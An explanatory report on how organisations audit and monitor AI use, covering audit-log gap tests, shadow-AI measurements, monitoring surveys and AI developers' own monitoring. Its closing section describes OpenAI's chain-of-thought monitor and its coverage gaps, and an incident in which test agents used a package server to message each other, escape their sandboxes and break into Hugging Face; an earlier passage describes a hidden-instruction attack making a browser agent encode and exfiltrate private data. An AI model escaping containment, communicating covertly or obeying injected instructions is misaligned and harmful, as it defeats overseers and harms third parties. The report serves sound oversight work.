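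3. **Add a control.** Have a person open one of the files by hand. If that entry is missing too, the problem probably lies in the general logging. The Bedrock customer's call through the standard endpoint did the same job.
4. **Perform the actions.** Use every route that staff use, such as laptops, phones, scheduled tasks and other agents. Vary the wording of requests, include some actions that should fail, and note the time of each.
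5. **Wait.** Datadog Security Labs allowed 24 hours.
6. **Search in two places.** Look in the supplier's log and in the SIEM. An entry that appears only in the supplier's log was lost on the way.
7. **Compare the contents.** An entry without a file name or an error code counts as a failure.

Dana's company might get results like these, which are invented:

| Test action | Entries expected | Entries found | Likely explanation |
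|---|---|---|---|
| A person opens file A by hand | 1 naming A | 1 naming A | General logging works |
| The assistant summarises file B after ten differently worded requests | 10 naming B | 10, of which 7 name B | The AI product omits some file names |
| An administrator changes an agent's sign-in settings ten times | 10 | 6 | The product drops some entries |
| A scheduled task reads file C ten times | 10 naming C | 10 in the supplier's log, none in the SIEM | The connection to the SIEM is faulty |

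Documented exclusions are a good source of difficult test cases. Microsoft says that the telemetry Copilot Studio sends to Agent 365 leaves out sessions without a sign-in, agents that serve several organisations, and agents with names longer than 42 characters. Testers who use only short agent names would miss the last exclusion.

Some entries are missing for ordinary reasons. *Control 1.7 — Troubleshooting*, from a guide for financial firms, lists searches that reach a limit of 5,000 rows, a SIEM that isn't taking in Copilot records, and a licence change that shortens retention. Kovrr says that many organisations collect only traces by default, so they miss the security details that several agents record in logs.

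Repeating a test matters because faults can be intermittent. If a product drops one log entry in three at random, it has a 67% chance of passing a single attempt but less than a 2% chance of passing ten in a row. Even 20 passes in 20 attempts don't prove much about rare faults, since a product that loses one entry in ten would pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

The company should repeat the test after every product update and also on a regular schedule, because suppliers change cloud products without asking customers to install anything. Datadog Security Labs found that entries that appeared in October were missing again in November. A small daily check can be automated. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests submitting a prompt and looking for the matching `user_prompt` event, which would quickly reveal a collector that had stopped working.

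### How many entries are missing

A failed test shows that a gap exists, but not how often it affected real work. Korman wrote that any organisation with Copilot licences probably had an incorrect audit log. Some plausibly did, since Korman first found the fault by accident, but the account does not say how many requests were affected or describe anyone using the flaw to steal data.

Customers can't easily check whether their own audit logs are incomplete. They could search for old Copilot entries that list no files, but many ordinary questions don't involve a file and produce the same kind of entry. Where the audit log keeps records for only one year, entries from before the August 2025 fix have expired.

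It is sometimes possible to estimate the number of actions that no log recorded. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. It needs two incomplete records of the same activity. Suppose an agent's telemetry contains 90 actions, and the business systems show the lasting results of 60 actions, 54 of which are also in the telemetry. The telemetry therefore caught 54 of the 60 actions that can be checked, or 90%. If it caught the same share of all actions, the total is

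90 × 60 / 54 = 100

The two records together contain 96 different actions, so about four are missing from both.

Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that carried the telemetry. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from every log. The estimated total was typically off by about four actions, and its 95% range included the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, mostly timing problems. If those all count as failures, 269 of 300 is too low to show that the method met its target of 90%.

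Without the record of lasting results, leaving only the two telemetry logs, the range included the true total in just 10 of the 277 runs, because the same interruptions had damaged both logs. The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no visible result, the range included the true total only 19% of the time but looked almost as precise as before.

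The method wouldn't help with the Copilot flaw, because Theodoro counts only actions that change something or send data out, and reading a file does neither.

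## Measurements of AI use outside central logging

A company can test a product's log only if it knows that staff use the product. Suppose Dana wants a summary of customer 4471's payment history, so she copies it from the finance system into her free personal ChatGPT account. The finance log shows that she opened the history, which is part of her job. OpenAI stores the conversation under her account, and the company cannot look it up or export it.

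"Shadow AI" is AI use at work that an organisation has not approved or cannot see. Approval and visibility don't always go together, because an approved product's log can have gaps, and a network log can show staff visiting a banned AI service.

### Six routes and the traces they leave

| Route | What central logging lacks | What trace remains | What restores some visibility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
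| Personal accounts | The conversation and the supplier's audit log | Web connections; expense claims for paid plans | Software that identifies the account in use | The employer also sees private use |
| Browser extensions and AI browsers | What the AI read and clicked | Lists of installed software; web connections | An approved list of extensions and browsers | Reviewing requests; staff lose some tools |
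| Agents and models on an employee's machine | Prompts, replies and tool calls | Programs started, files opened, models downloaded | Security software on the machine; telemetry that staff can't switch off | Separate set-up for each tool; more data to store |
| AI features in approved software | Whether a person or the AI feature opened a record | Ordinary access entries; changes to settings | Leaving a feature off until the supplier can export its records | Repeated reviews; delayed features |
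| Connectors that one employee authorises | What the AI service read afterwards, and why | The access grant; reads in the employee's name | Administrator approval of new grants | Delays, and extra work for administrators |
| Sessions on a supplier's servers | The agent's steps | Sign-ins from the supplier's addresses; access grants; bills | The supplier's own export | Often a more expensive plan |

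#### Personal accounts

An ordinary network log would show that Dana's laptop connected to chatgpt.com, but it would show the same for a colleague using the company's own ChatGPT licence. To tell them apart, the company needs software that can see which account is signed in. Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks where company data goes, does this with a browser extension, according to its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report*. A gateway can do it by decrypting, inspecting and re-encrypting web traffic. Either way, the employer may also see private conversations, so the European rules on monitoring staff apply. Neither method works on a private phone with a mobile connection.

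A work email address doesn't reliably show that an employer manages an AI account. An employee could open a free account with her work address, and it would look like a company account in a list of users. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells browser security software, found that 14.39% of conversations under corporate identities ran on personal licences. The employer might find such an account through the supplier's welcome message, if the message is still in its email system. Requiring single sign-on is a better remedy, because the AI service then checks each log-in with the employer's identity system, which records it. Suppliers often reserve this feature for business plans.

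#### Browser extensions and AI browsers

An extension runs inside the browser and can read a page after the browser has decrypted it. If Dana had installed one that summarises web pages, it could send the payment history to the extension's supplier without her copying anything. A tool that monitors only pasted text would not detect this. LayerX found at least one AI extension on the browsers of 14.55% of users in companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, 17.70% in mid-sized companies and 9.53% in those with more than 2,500. About 42% of AI extensions asked for permission to run code in web pages, compared with 15% of all extensions.

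An AI browser has a built-in agent that can work in any site where the user is already signed in. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) describes an attack that LayerX's researchers demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When the user clicked a link containing a hidden instruction, the agent collected private information, encoded it so that security checks wouldn't recognise it, and sent it to an outside server. If the agent read a user's email in such an attack, the email system would record the reads as the user's own.

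A monitoring extension works only in the browsers where the company has installed it, so staff who can install a second browser can bypass it unintentionally.

#### Agents and models on an employee's machine

The six-month update to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) found that the share of developers using AI coding assistants rose from 49.5% in December 2025 to 60.5% in May, then fell to 55.5% in June. Use has also spread beyond developers. The number of people running the Claude, ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot desktop apps grew by 43.2% between January and June. These apps can read local files and carry out actions, so a list of the AI websites that staff visit records little of what the apps do.

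User counts also don't show how heavily developers use each agent. In companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers started Claude Code 6.45 times per machine per day and OpenAI's Codex 2.15 times.

A model that runs entirely on a laptop leaves even fewer records. Netskope, which sells a service that inspects companies' web traffic, found that 41% of organisations used Ollama, a free program for downloading and running models. The download crosses the network, but the prompts don't have to. Security software on the laptop could show that Ollama was running and perhaps which files another program opened for it, but not what Dana asked. Recording the prompts would require instrumentation in the program that calls the model, or probes like AgentSight's.

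Bills can help reveal misuse when other records are misleading. LayerX's researchers showed that a malicious extension could steal the keys that Cursor, an AI code editor, keeps in a database on the developer's machine. A thief could then use an AI service from anywhere, and the supplier would record the activity under the developer's key. A sudden rise in the bill might be the first sign of the theft.

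#### Features inside approved software

Suppose the finance system's supplier adds a "summarise this customer" button. The traffic still goes to the same address, nobody signs in to anything new, and there may be no extra charge. The log might again show only Dana's name. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* lists AI features in everyday office tools among the main remaining gaps in Europe, because many security programmes don't detect them.

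Dana's company can find such features by reading release notes and checking the product's settings. This takes little work for one product, but a company with 300 applications would have to keep doing it for all of them.

#### Connectors

If an employee connects a ChatGPT account to the company's SharePoint files, the identity system normally records who gave access, to which application, with which permissions, and when. After that, OpenAI's and Microsoft's servers exchange data directly, without involving the employee's laptop. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that data can keep flowing without an employee deciding on each transfer.

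LayerX found that only 0.16% of users had used a connector, or about one person in a company of 500. Those users had an average of 4.5 connectors each, most commonly to SharePoint, email and code repositories. The 0.16% figure may already be out of date. Netskope reported in July 2026 that the number of people using remote MCP servers had risen by 250% in ten weeks, and the number of transactions by 375%. Netskope's counts exclude servers on the user's own machine or inside the company's network.

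Reviewing access grants probably takes the least work of the measures for the six routes, since the identity system already lists them. The review also shows what an AI service could reach, which the company would need to know after a breach at the supplier, but not what the service actually read.

#### Sessions on a supplier's servers

Dana could start a cloud agent from her phone and have it work in a finance system that also runs in the cloud. None of the traffic would pass through the company's network or her laptop. If she used a company account, the supplier might export the agent's events, as Anthropic does in reduced form for Cowork's cloud sessions. The company would get no export from a personal account.

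The finance system may still log the address each request came from. If Dana's requests normally come from her home or office, an alert rule could flag one from a data centre. The company could also block connections from the supplier's addresses, but that would cut off any approved agents that use them.

### What the traffic measurements found

The best-known figures come from companies that record how their customers' staff use AI.

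According to Netskope's 2026 Cloud and Threat Report, the share of generative AI users with personal AI accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share with both rose from 4% to 9%, so about 38% used only personal accounts at the end of the period.

The newer report, for June 2025 to July 2026, divides users differently: 56% used only company-managed applications, 30% used only personal ones, and 14% used both. In total, 44% used personal applications, three points below the earlier 47%. The 30% figure is not comparable with the 47% because it excludes people who used both kinds. Netskope also drew the newer data from a subset of its customers that may not match the earlier group. It says the decline stopped around March 2026 and has since reversed slightly.

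The growing overlap suggests that buying licences solves only part of the problem. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) gives plausible reasons why people keep using their own accounts. Company versions can be slower or have lower limits, employees may already be signed in to a private account, and some don't know that the company has a licence.

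LayerX counted conversations instead of people, and found 47.11% of them under personal identities. It's a coincidence that this matches Netskope's 47%. Adding the conversations that ran on personal licences under a work address gives

47.11% + (14.39% × 52.89%) = 54.7%

so the company managed fewer than half of the conversations. ChatGPT accounts for nearly three-quarters of those under personal identities, because it had 55% of all conversations and 62% of its own were personal. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, which comes with a work account, the personal share was 9%.

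LayerX's data comes from its software in customers' browsers. LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026* (2026) says this software is on more than a million devices, but the AI usage report does not say how many companies or what dates its percentages cover.

Akamai, a cloud and security company, published the same 47.11% in August 2026, but it had just bought LayerX and used its data, so its figure doesn't confirm LayerX's finding. Gomez (2026) repeats the finding on Akamai's blog in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, and PPC Land reported it as news, so a reader could come across one measurement four times. Akamai's text also describes the 14.4% on personal licences as a share of all conversations, although its chart gives it as a share of those under corporate identities. Treating it as a share of all conversations would raise the total from 54.7% to 61.5%.

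Cyberhaven studied 222 companies in 2025 and got a much lower figure for ChatGPT.

| Product | LayerX: conversations under non-corporate identities | Cyberhaven: usage through personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.86% | 32.3% |
| Gemini | 37.85% | 24.9% |
| Claude | 61.09% | 58.2% |

Cyberhaven's and LayerX's figures nearly agree on Claude but differ by a factor of two on ChatGPT. Cyberhaven's customers may have bought more ChatGPT licences than LayerX's. Cyberhaven also measures events such as copying data into a tool, so someone who pastes ten documents into one conversation would count for more in its figures than in LayerX's.

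Cyberhaven's summary says that a third of employees use AI through personal accounts. That can't be right as worded, because only 33.4% of employees at the median company in its data used AI tools at all. Cyberhaven probably reported a share of usage as a share of people.

### Harmonic's 64.5%

Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) reports that 64.5% of AI activity on personal accounts was work. Harmonic, which sells AI monitoring, recorded about 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions over seven weeks ending in April 2026 and used a language model to classify each conversation as business, personal or ambiguous. The figure covers only personal accounts used on monitored devices, and it is not the share of all AI use that happens on personal accounts.

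Harmonic doesn't state that share, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Personal use made up 13.3% of all minutes. Of that, 29.9% took place on paid consumer plans and 15.5% on free or guest accounts, so personal use of personal accounts came to about 6% of all minutes. If those minutes are the 35.5% of personal-account time that wasn't work, then

6% / 0.355 ≈ 17%

of all AI time was on personal accounts, and about 11% was work on personal accounts. Work of all kinds took up 74.6% of the time, so roughly 15% of the work was on personal accounts. The calculation leaves out ambiguous conversations, but even if all of those were on personal accounts, the total would stay below a third.

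Harmonic warns that companies governing only their own accounts cover "a minority of where work actually happens". Its own data seems to suggest the opposite, at least for the companies it monitors.

THE Journal's *1 in 10 AI Prompts Could Expose Sensitive Data* (2025) reports an earlier Harmonic finding that 63.8% of ChatGPT users were on the free tier. This is a share of users, so it should not be confused with the 64.5% figure, which is a share of time. In 2025 Harmonic also examined 22.5 million prompts and file uploads and found 579,113 pieces of sensitive data, of which 98,034, or 16.9%, went through free personal accounts. A privacy officer might care most about this last number, since a personal account containing customers' payment histories is more worrying than one used to look up synonyms.

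### One department, five percentages

Accurate measurements of the same AI use can differ widely. Consider a hypothetical department in which ten people use AI. Six use only company accounts and have 20 conversations a week each. Three use only personal accounts and have 10 each. One person has 20 on each kind of account. Conversations last seven minutes on company accounts and five on personal ones, close to what Harmonic found for ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Free. Each conversation takes five requests to the model. A coding agent on a company account makes another 2,000 requests on its own.

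| What somebody counts | Personal accounts | All accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with any personal use | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Conversations | 50 | 190 | 26% |
| Minutes | 250 | 1,230 | 20% |
| Requests to a model | 250 | 2,950 | 8% |
| Minutes of work on personal accounts | 160 | 250 on personal accounts only | 64% |

All five are correct. A manager can use the number of people to see how many employees to talk to, and the number of conversations to estimate roughly how many exchanges are missing from the logs. According to TechRadar, Harmonic argues for measuring minutes because longer sessions tend to expose more data. The share of requests falls as soon as a company puts an agent on its own account, even if nobody's habits change.

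Counting organisations gives the highest percentages, because one developer is enough for a whole company to be counted. Netskope found that 75% of organisations used Claude Code and that 70% connected to the address through which programs use OpenAI's models.

### What the sensors can't count

Each of these companies sells a product to address the gap it measures. Netskope recommends a central gateway for AI traffic, LayerX recommends starting with the browser, and Cyberhaven recommends following data across applications and devices. They may well have built these products because they believed the gap existed, but each found its largest problem where its own sensor works, and none has published the underlying data for others to check.

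Their customers also aren't a random sample of employers, which could bias the results in either direction. Harmonic calls its customers "security-conscious", and such companies may have given more of their staff proper licences than most. But a company might also buy a monitoring product because shadow AI has become a problem there.

The sensors miss some use. Harmonic records personal accounts only on managed devices or those with its software installed. If Dana photographs her screen with her phone and gives the picture to an AI app, none of these companies would count it. Okta, which sells single sign-on, tracks more than 100 AI products through its sign-in records. These records are a good measure of which products companies have connected, but they don't include personal ChatGPT accounts.

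Even simple totals vary with the sensor. LayerX found that 18% of users used AI in a given week. Netskope found that 59% did in its median organisation in mid-2026, up from 34% a year before. Yet Netskope's earlier report said that only 15% of users interacted with AI apps each *month* in the year to October 2025. Netskope can't have measured the same people in the same way both times. Counts of AI applications also differ. Netskope found an average of eight per organisation in 2025, and Cyberhaven a median of 54. Presumably the companies define AI applications, or their use, differently.

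The published percentages differ so much that the safest conclusion is that personal accounts are common even in companies that pay for monitoring, and that no published percentage can be applied to another company. Dana's company would learn more from a month of its own network and sign-in records.

LayerX describes conversations under personal identities as "completely outside of the scope of enterprise AI security". They were missing from the AI suppliers' company logs, but LayerX's own software had recorded them. A company without a sensor in the browser would find such conversations much harder to see.

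### Does blocking push AI use out of sight?

Harmonic argues that if a company blocks personal accounts without offering an alternative, staff will switch to other AI tools, private devices, home networks and mobile hotspots, and the company will lose what visibility it had. This is plausible, particularly for people who can do the task on a phone, but Harmonic gives no measurements to support it. Its one example is an organisation that found engineers using 15 coding tools, gave them an approved one, and added alerts for passwords and keys. Exposure of passwords and keys reportedly fell to zero. That is a good result for offering an alternative, but the example doesn't show what blocking does, because the organisation didn't try it.

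Netskope, by contrast, concludes that blocking has generally been very effective. It found that 90% of organisations block at least some AI applications, and that the average organisation actively blocks ten. The number of AI applications Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number in use at an average organisation rose only from six to eight.

The small rise is fair evidence against one part of Harmonic's argument. If blocked users were trying one tool after another on their work laptops, Netskope should have seen the number of applications climb faster. The rise doesn't show whether users moved to their phones, because the sensor would record the same thing whether Dana gave up or switched to her own device. The growth in available applications is also a poor benchmark, since most people wouldn't try hundreds of new AI tools even if nobody stopped them. Cyberhaven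 found that the number of applications per company fell slightly in the year to mid-2026, while the data moving in and out of them grew by 80%. It says it doesn't know whether security teams or users' own preferences caused the fall.

There is even less evidence on whether heavy monitoring has the same effect as blocking. An employee who knows that the company reads every prompt has a reason to use a phone for an embarrassing question, and perhaps for a work question too. None of these measurements compares staff before and after monitoring began, and most couldn't, because the sensor that records people's AI use might also change their behaviour.

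A company could instead look for signs that staff are moving data to private devices, which they usually have to do before using AI there, often through personal email or cloud storage. Netskope found that the share of users uploading data to personal cloud apps rose by 21% over the year, to 31%, although overall traffic to personal cloud accounts hardly changed. Netskope doesn't connect this rise with AI, and people have many other reasons to upload files. But if Dana's company blocked AI tools in half of its departments and uploads rose only in those, it would have reason to suspect that staff had moved their AI use to private devices. This comparison would still miss anyone who retyped a few figures or took a photograph.

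## Surveys of who monitors AI and how well

A network sensor can record that employees use an AI service, but not whether anyone at the company is responsible for monitoring it. Surveys are a practical way to find that out across many companies. The answers are good evidence of who respondents think is responsible and what obstacles they face, but weaker evidence of how much AI activity a company records, because respondents can report only what they know about.

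### Who is responsible

Splunk, a Cisco company, sells observability software, which engineers use to work out from telemetry what a system is doing. For its State of Observability 2026, Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owned AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it.

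If nobody owns the job, alerts about an agent may go unanswered. If another team owns it, that team may monitor the agent well, but the engineers who have to repair the agent may not have access to the records. The 42% also depends on whom Splunk surveyed, because in a company where the security team monitors AI, an engineer would say that another team was responsible and a security analyst wouldn't. Some of the 38% may not know who the owner is, which would also be a problem.

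*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal system thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance fault, while security analysts see what looks like an attack. Suppose invoice-assistant did this to the finance system in Dana's name. The engineers might restart the finance system while the analysts suspended Dana's account, and both teams could take some time to realise that they should have switched off the agent.

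Among Splunk's respondents, 81% said that monitoring AI had increased collaboration between observability and security teams, and the share whose teams exchange data rose from 74% to 84% in a year (Gibson, 2026, *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*). IBM's 2026 study of companies that had suffered data breaches seems to conflict with this. It found that only 19% of organisations coordinated their governance and security teams' work on AI, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

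The two results are compatible. Splunk asked about a change in collaboration, so teams that went from meeting once a year to twice could truthfully say they collaborate more. IBM asked about governance staff, who write the rules for AI and are often not the people who run the monitoring. Its question also let respondents tick several answers, and a company that didn't tick coordination may still do some.

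Poor coordination between teams also predates AI agents. ITOps Times reports that in a 2026 survey by SolarWinds, which sells monitoring software, 75% of respondents said it hindered observability in general. Companies may be having trouble assigning AI monitoring partly because they never settled who monitors their other systems.

### How well people think they monitor

In Splunk's survey, 87% of respondents called AI monitoring a priority. Most (85%) said visibility into hallucinations, which are answers that a model makes up, was important, and 58% said they were effective at it.

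Journalists have described that last figure in ways that mean different things. Palmer writes that 58% can "effectively monitor" for hallucinations, while Pogorelec writes that they can "reliably catch" them. An engineer who reads a sample of replies every week might honestly claim to monitor effectively, but not to catch hallucinations reliably. If invoice-assistant sent 200 reminders in a week and invented a due date in one of them, an engineer who read 20 at random would have a 90% chance of missing it.

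Another answer casts some doubt on the 58%. Gibson reports that 56% were unable to measure things such as the quality of a model's responses. If both percentages cover all respondents, the smallest possible overlap is

56% + 58% − 100% = 14%

so at least one respondent in seven claimed to be effective at monitoring for invented answers without being able to measure the quality of answers. A few may have had a sensible reason, such as a tool that checks facts but gives no overall score. The others probably either understood the questions differently or overrated their monitoring.

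The consulting firm Deloitte asked more senior people a broader question. *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (Deloitte, 2026) found that 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% planned to deploy agents within two years. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders, from directors to board members, in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business. Deloitte wanted to learn about organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so ordinary companies may well have been further behind.

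The gap between 21% and 74% is less alarming than it sounds because it compares governance in 2025 with plans for 2027. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* reports that only 23% were already using agents at least moderately, and a company without agents has little reason to have a mature way of governing them. The number of companies in both the 23% and the 21% would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from the totals. Governance also covers permissions and approvals, so a company could keep excellent logs and still describe its governance as immature.

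The figure is more than a year old, and the need for records is likely to grow. In Deloitte's newer survey, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. If people approve fewer steps in advance, they will depend more on logs to check what happened.

### Tools and bills

Survey respondents can explain why monitoring is poor, which traffic data can't show. About half of Splunk's respondents said their observability tools weren't built for AI. Cisco (2025) reported that nearly half of respondents to the previous year's survey said monitoring AI had made their jobs harder.

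Cost is the other common complaint. *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) reports that in 57% of organisations, observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. That share is surprisingly high, and it depends on whether respondents counted only software and storage or included their own salaries. A Splunk executive told Dubie that an agent in live use produces four to five times more telemetry, presumably than an ordinary application. About half of the respondents had received an unexpected telemetry bill during the year.

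*The State of Observability, 2026* (2026) also found rising costs. Grafana Labs, another seller of observability software, surveyed 300 IT and engineering decision-makers, and 78% said their spending had increased over the past year.

These bills affect what evidence is available because the team that pays them often decides what to keep. An engineering manager who has to cut costs can keep only a sample of traces or stop recording text, and the dashboards will still work. An auditor may discover the missing records only after a complaint.

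### Shadow AI in companies that had a breach

IBM's study covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it (IBM, 2026). The researchers held 3,558 interviews across 17 industries (ComplexDiscovery, *Policy without control*, 2026). Breached companies aren't typical, but they make useful respondents because they have had a strong reason to investigate what their staff were using.

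ComplexDiscovery reports that 43% of organisations had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) gives the 43% as a share of incidents instead of organisations. ComplexDiscovery's reading fits better with IBM's (2025) announcement that one in five organisations had reported a breach due to shadow AI.

The rise is much too large to be due to chance in samples of about 600. Staff may have used more unapproved AI, or investigators may have got better at finding it. Part of the rise could also come from a change of wording, because incidents "involving" shadow AI are a broader category than breaches "due to" it. Ponemon also recruits a different group of companies each year, so the rise doesn't mean that the same companies got worse.

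The share of companies that have shadow AI is probably much higher than 43%, because personal accounts appeared in the traffic measurements even at companies that pay for monitoring. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, about $400,000 more than the average for all breaches. This difference doesn't show that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive, since large companies may have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

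#### Audits for unapproved AI

ComplexDiscovery reports that 32% of companies in the study had a finished AI policy, down from 37%, and that 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34%. The fall in finished policies is weak evidence of a trend, because even if both samples had been random, chance would produce a five-point gap about one time in 15.

The audit figure may be worse than it looks. In 2025 IBM gave the 34% as a share of organisations that already had an AI policy, whereas ComplexDiscovery treats the 29% as a share of all breached organisations. If the newer figure has the same base as the older one, the share of all breached organisations that carry out these audits is only

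29% × 32% ≈ 9%

Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says that 46% of organisations secured the accounts and keys that software uses in AI workflows, and that 36% of those monitored how the accounts behaved. About 17% of the whole sample therefore did both, so most organisations had no such monitoring to detect an agent's service account reading unusual records.

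### Could they prove that an agent did it?

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and online fraud, asked more directly about attribution. In its February survey of 300 enterprise leaders, only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). The figure excludes anyone who was fairly confident. Dana's company would need this kind of proof if customer 4471 complained about the payment history.

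Stojan also repeats the Cloud Security Alliance's figure that 68% of organisations can't tell agent activity from human activity, so its appearance there shouldn't count as new evidence.

*The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, makes the strongest claims. It reports that 35% of security leaders couldn't shut down a rogue agent, and that most organisations in an industry survey couldn't verify what their agents did across business systems. More than a third of those surveyed had already put agents into finance and accounting. These figures are too poorly documented to rely on heavily, because IDC doesn't name the industry survey or give a sample size for either result. IDC's director of content marketing also wrote the article.

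### What the respondents can't report

| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells | Answer most relevant to monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 2,050 operations and engineering staff | Observability software and a SIEM | 58% say they monitor for hallucinations effectively |
| IBM | 602 breached organisations | Security software and services | 29% regularly audit for unapproved AI |
| Arkose Labs | 300 enterprise leaders | Protection against bots and fraud | 26% are very confident they could prove an agent caused an incident |
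| Deloitte | 3,235 senior leaders | Consulting, including on agents | 21% report mature governance of agents |

People gave more favourable answers about general monitoring than about audits or proof. That makes sense, because "monitor" can mean anything from a chart of token use to a complete audit log, while proof that an agent caused an incident requires particular records. But the four groups differ too much for the table to show how far any one company falls short.

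Survey respondents can't count AI use they don't know about. Suppose an operations manager collects telemetry from all ten agents they know of, but staff have connected another 15 without telling anyone. The manager would honestly report full coverage, although the real figure is 40%. A company that audits for unapproved tools and finds some can therefore report lower coverage than a less careful company that never looks.

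Respondents also can't report logging faults they don't know about. In July 2025, a Microsoft customer could have answered in good faith that its audit log recorded every file Copilot opened. Only a test like Korman's would have shown that this was wrong.

ComplexDiscovery cites further weaknesses from the methodology section of IBM's study. Ponemon chose the companies by judgement, tended to reach those with more mature security programmes, and didn't test whether companies that declined to take part were different. This probably makes the governance results look better than they should, but nobody can measure by how much.

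Every sponsor in the table sells something that its findings help promote. In Gibson's article, Cisco's president recommends "common data platforms", which Splunk sells. Such a platform would let engineers and security analysts see the same looping agent, but somebody would still have to decide who stops it. The complaint about telemetry costs is a little more credible coming from Splunk, because it is partly about products like Splunk's own. However, Splunk also presents observability as the way to control AI spending.

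### Dividing the work

No single team can do all the work that these answers describe. Engineers run the agents and the collector, security analysts have the sign-in logs and the SIEM, and compliance officers know which records the company must keep. A reasonable division for invoice-assistant might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Related survey answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the agent's purpose and permissions | A named manager in the accounts department | 38% have no clear owner for AI monitoring |
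| Keep telemetry arriving and check the quality of replies | Engineering | 56% can't measure response quality |
| Join the records, respond to alerts and stop the agent | Security | 42% say a different team is responsible |
| Search for unapproved AI tools | Security | 29% audit for them regularly |
| Decide what to keep, for how long, and who may read it | Compliance | 19% coordinate governance and security |

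This is an inference from the answers, and none of the surveys tested whether companies that divide the work this way monitor AI better. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* says that companies are increasingly bringing IT, legal, compliance and business leaders together to oversee agents. A committee can set the rules, but one person needs the authority to switch off the looping agent, day or night.

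The teams also need to agree on changes that affect one another. If engineering wants to keep only one trace in ten to reduce its bill, compliance should have to approve that first.

Somebody outside IT should check the monitoring from time to time. Stojan cites a survey of 662 heads of security, not specifically about AI, in which 64% said they reported to IT leadership. In those companies, the security team may answer to the same executive as the engineers whose agents it monitors. A compliance officer or internal auditor would be better placed to point out that a log is incomplete.

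## What AI developers' own monitoring and incident investigations show

AI developers run agents on their own computers and can read records that customers rarely get, including the model's reasoning. If their monitoring fails, missing data is less likely to be the cause than at Dana's company. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what they had caught and missed. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, did the same after OpenAI's agents broke into it.

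### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A second model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything an agent saw and did in a session, including the tool calls and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). The monitor looks for behaviour that goes against what the user or OpenAI intended and grades how serious it is. OpenAI sends the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

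IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which is for rare cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden plan.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for OpenAI's safety and security teams to look at every one. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised one alert per 20,000 sessions. The number of cases the monitor missed is much harder to estimate. OpenAI's evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others that nobody had reported. Catching the reported cases is a fairly easy test, because employees mostly report conspicuous ones.

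OpenAI also reported how much of its traffic it monitors, which few companies do. Less than 0.1% was not covered, mostly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million sessions, that could still be as many as 20,000. These sessions may also be riskier than average, since an engineer who builds a custom setup often needs something the standard one doesn't allow.

The 99.9% figure covers only internal coding, though. OpenAI also runs agents when it trains and tests new models, and it later acknowledged in a technical report that its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on coding and not on this research work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face four months after the March account were running in a test, so the figure, even if accurate, didn't cover them.

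### Who saw the early signs

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, which were meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server OpenAI hosted for this purpose. They began using the server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

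The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, its shorter summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
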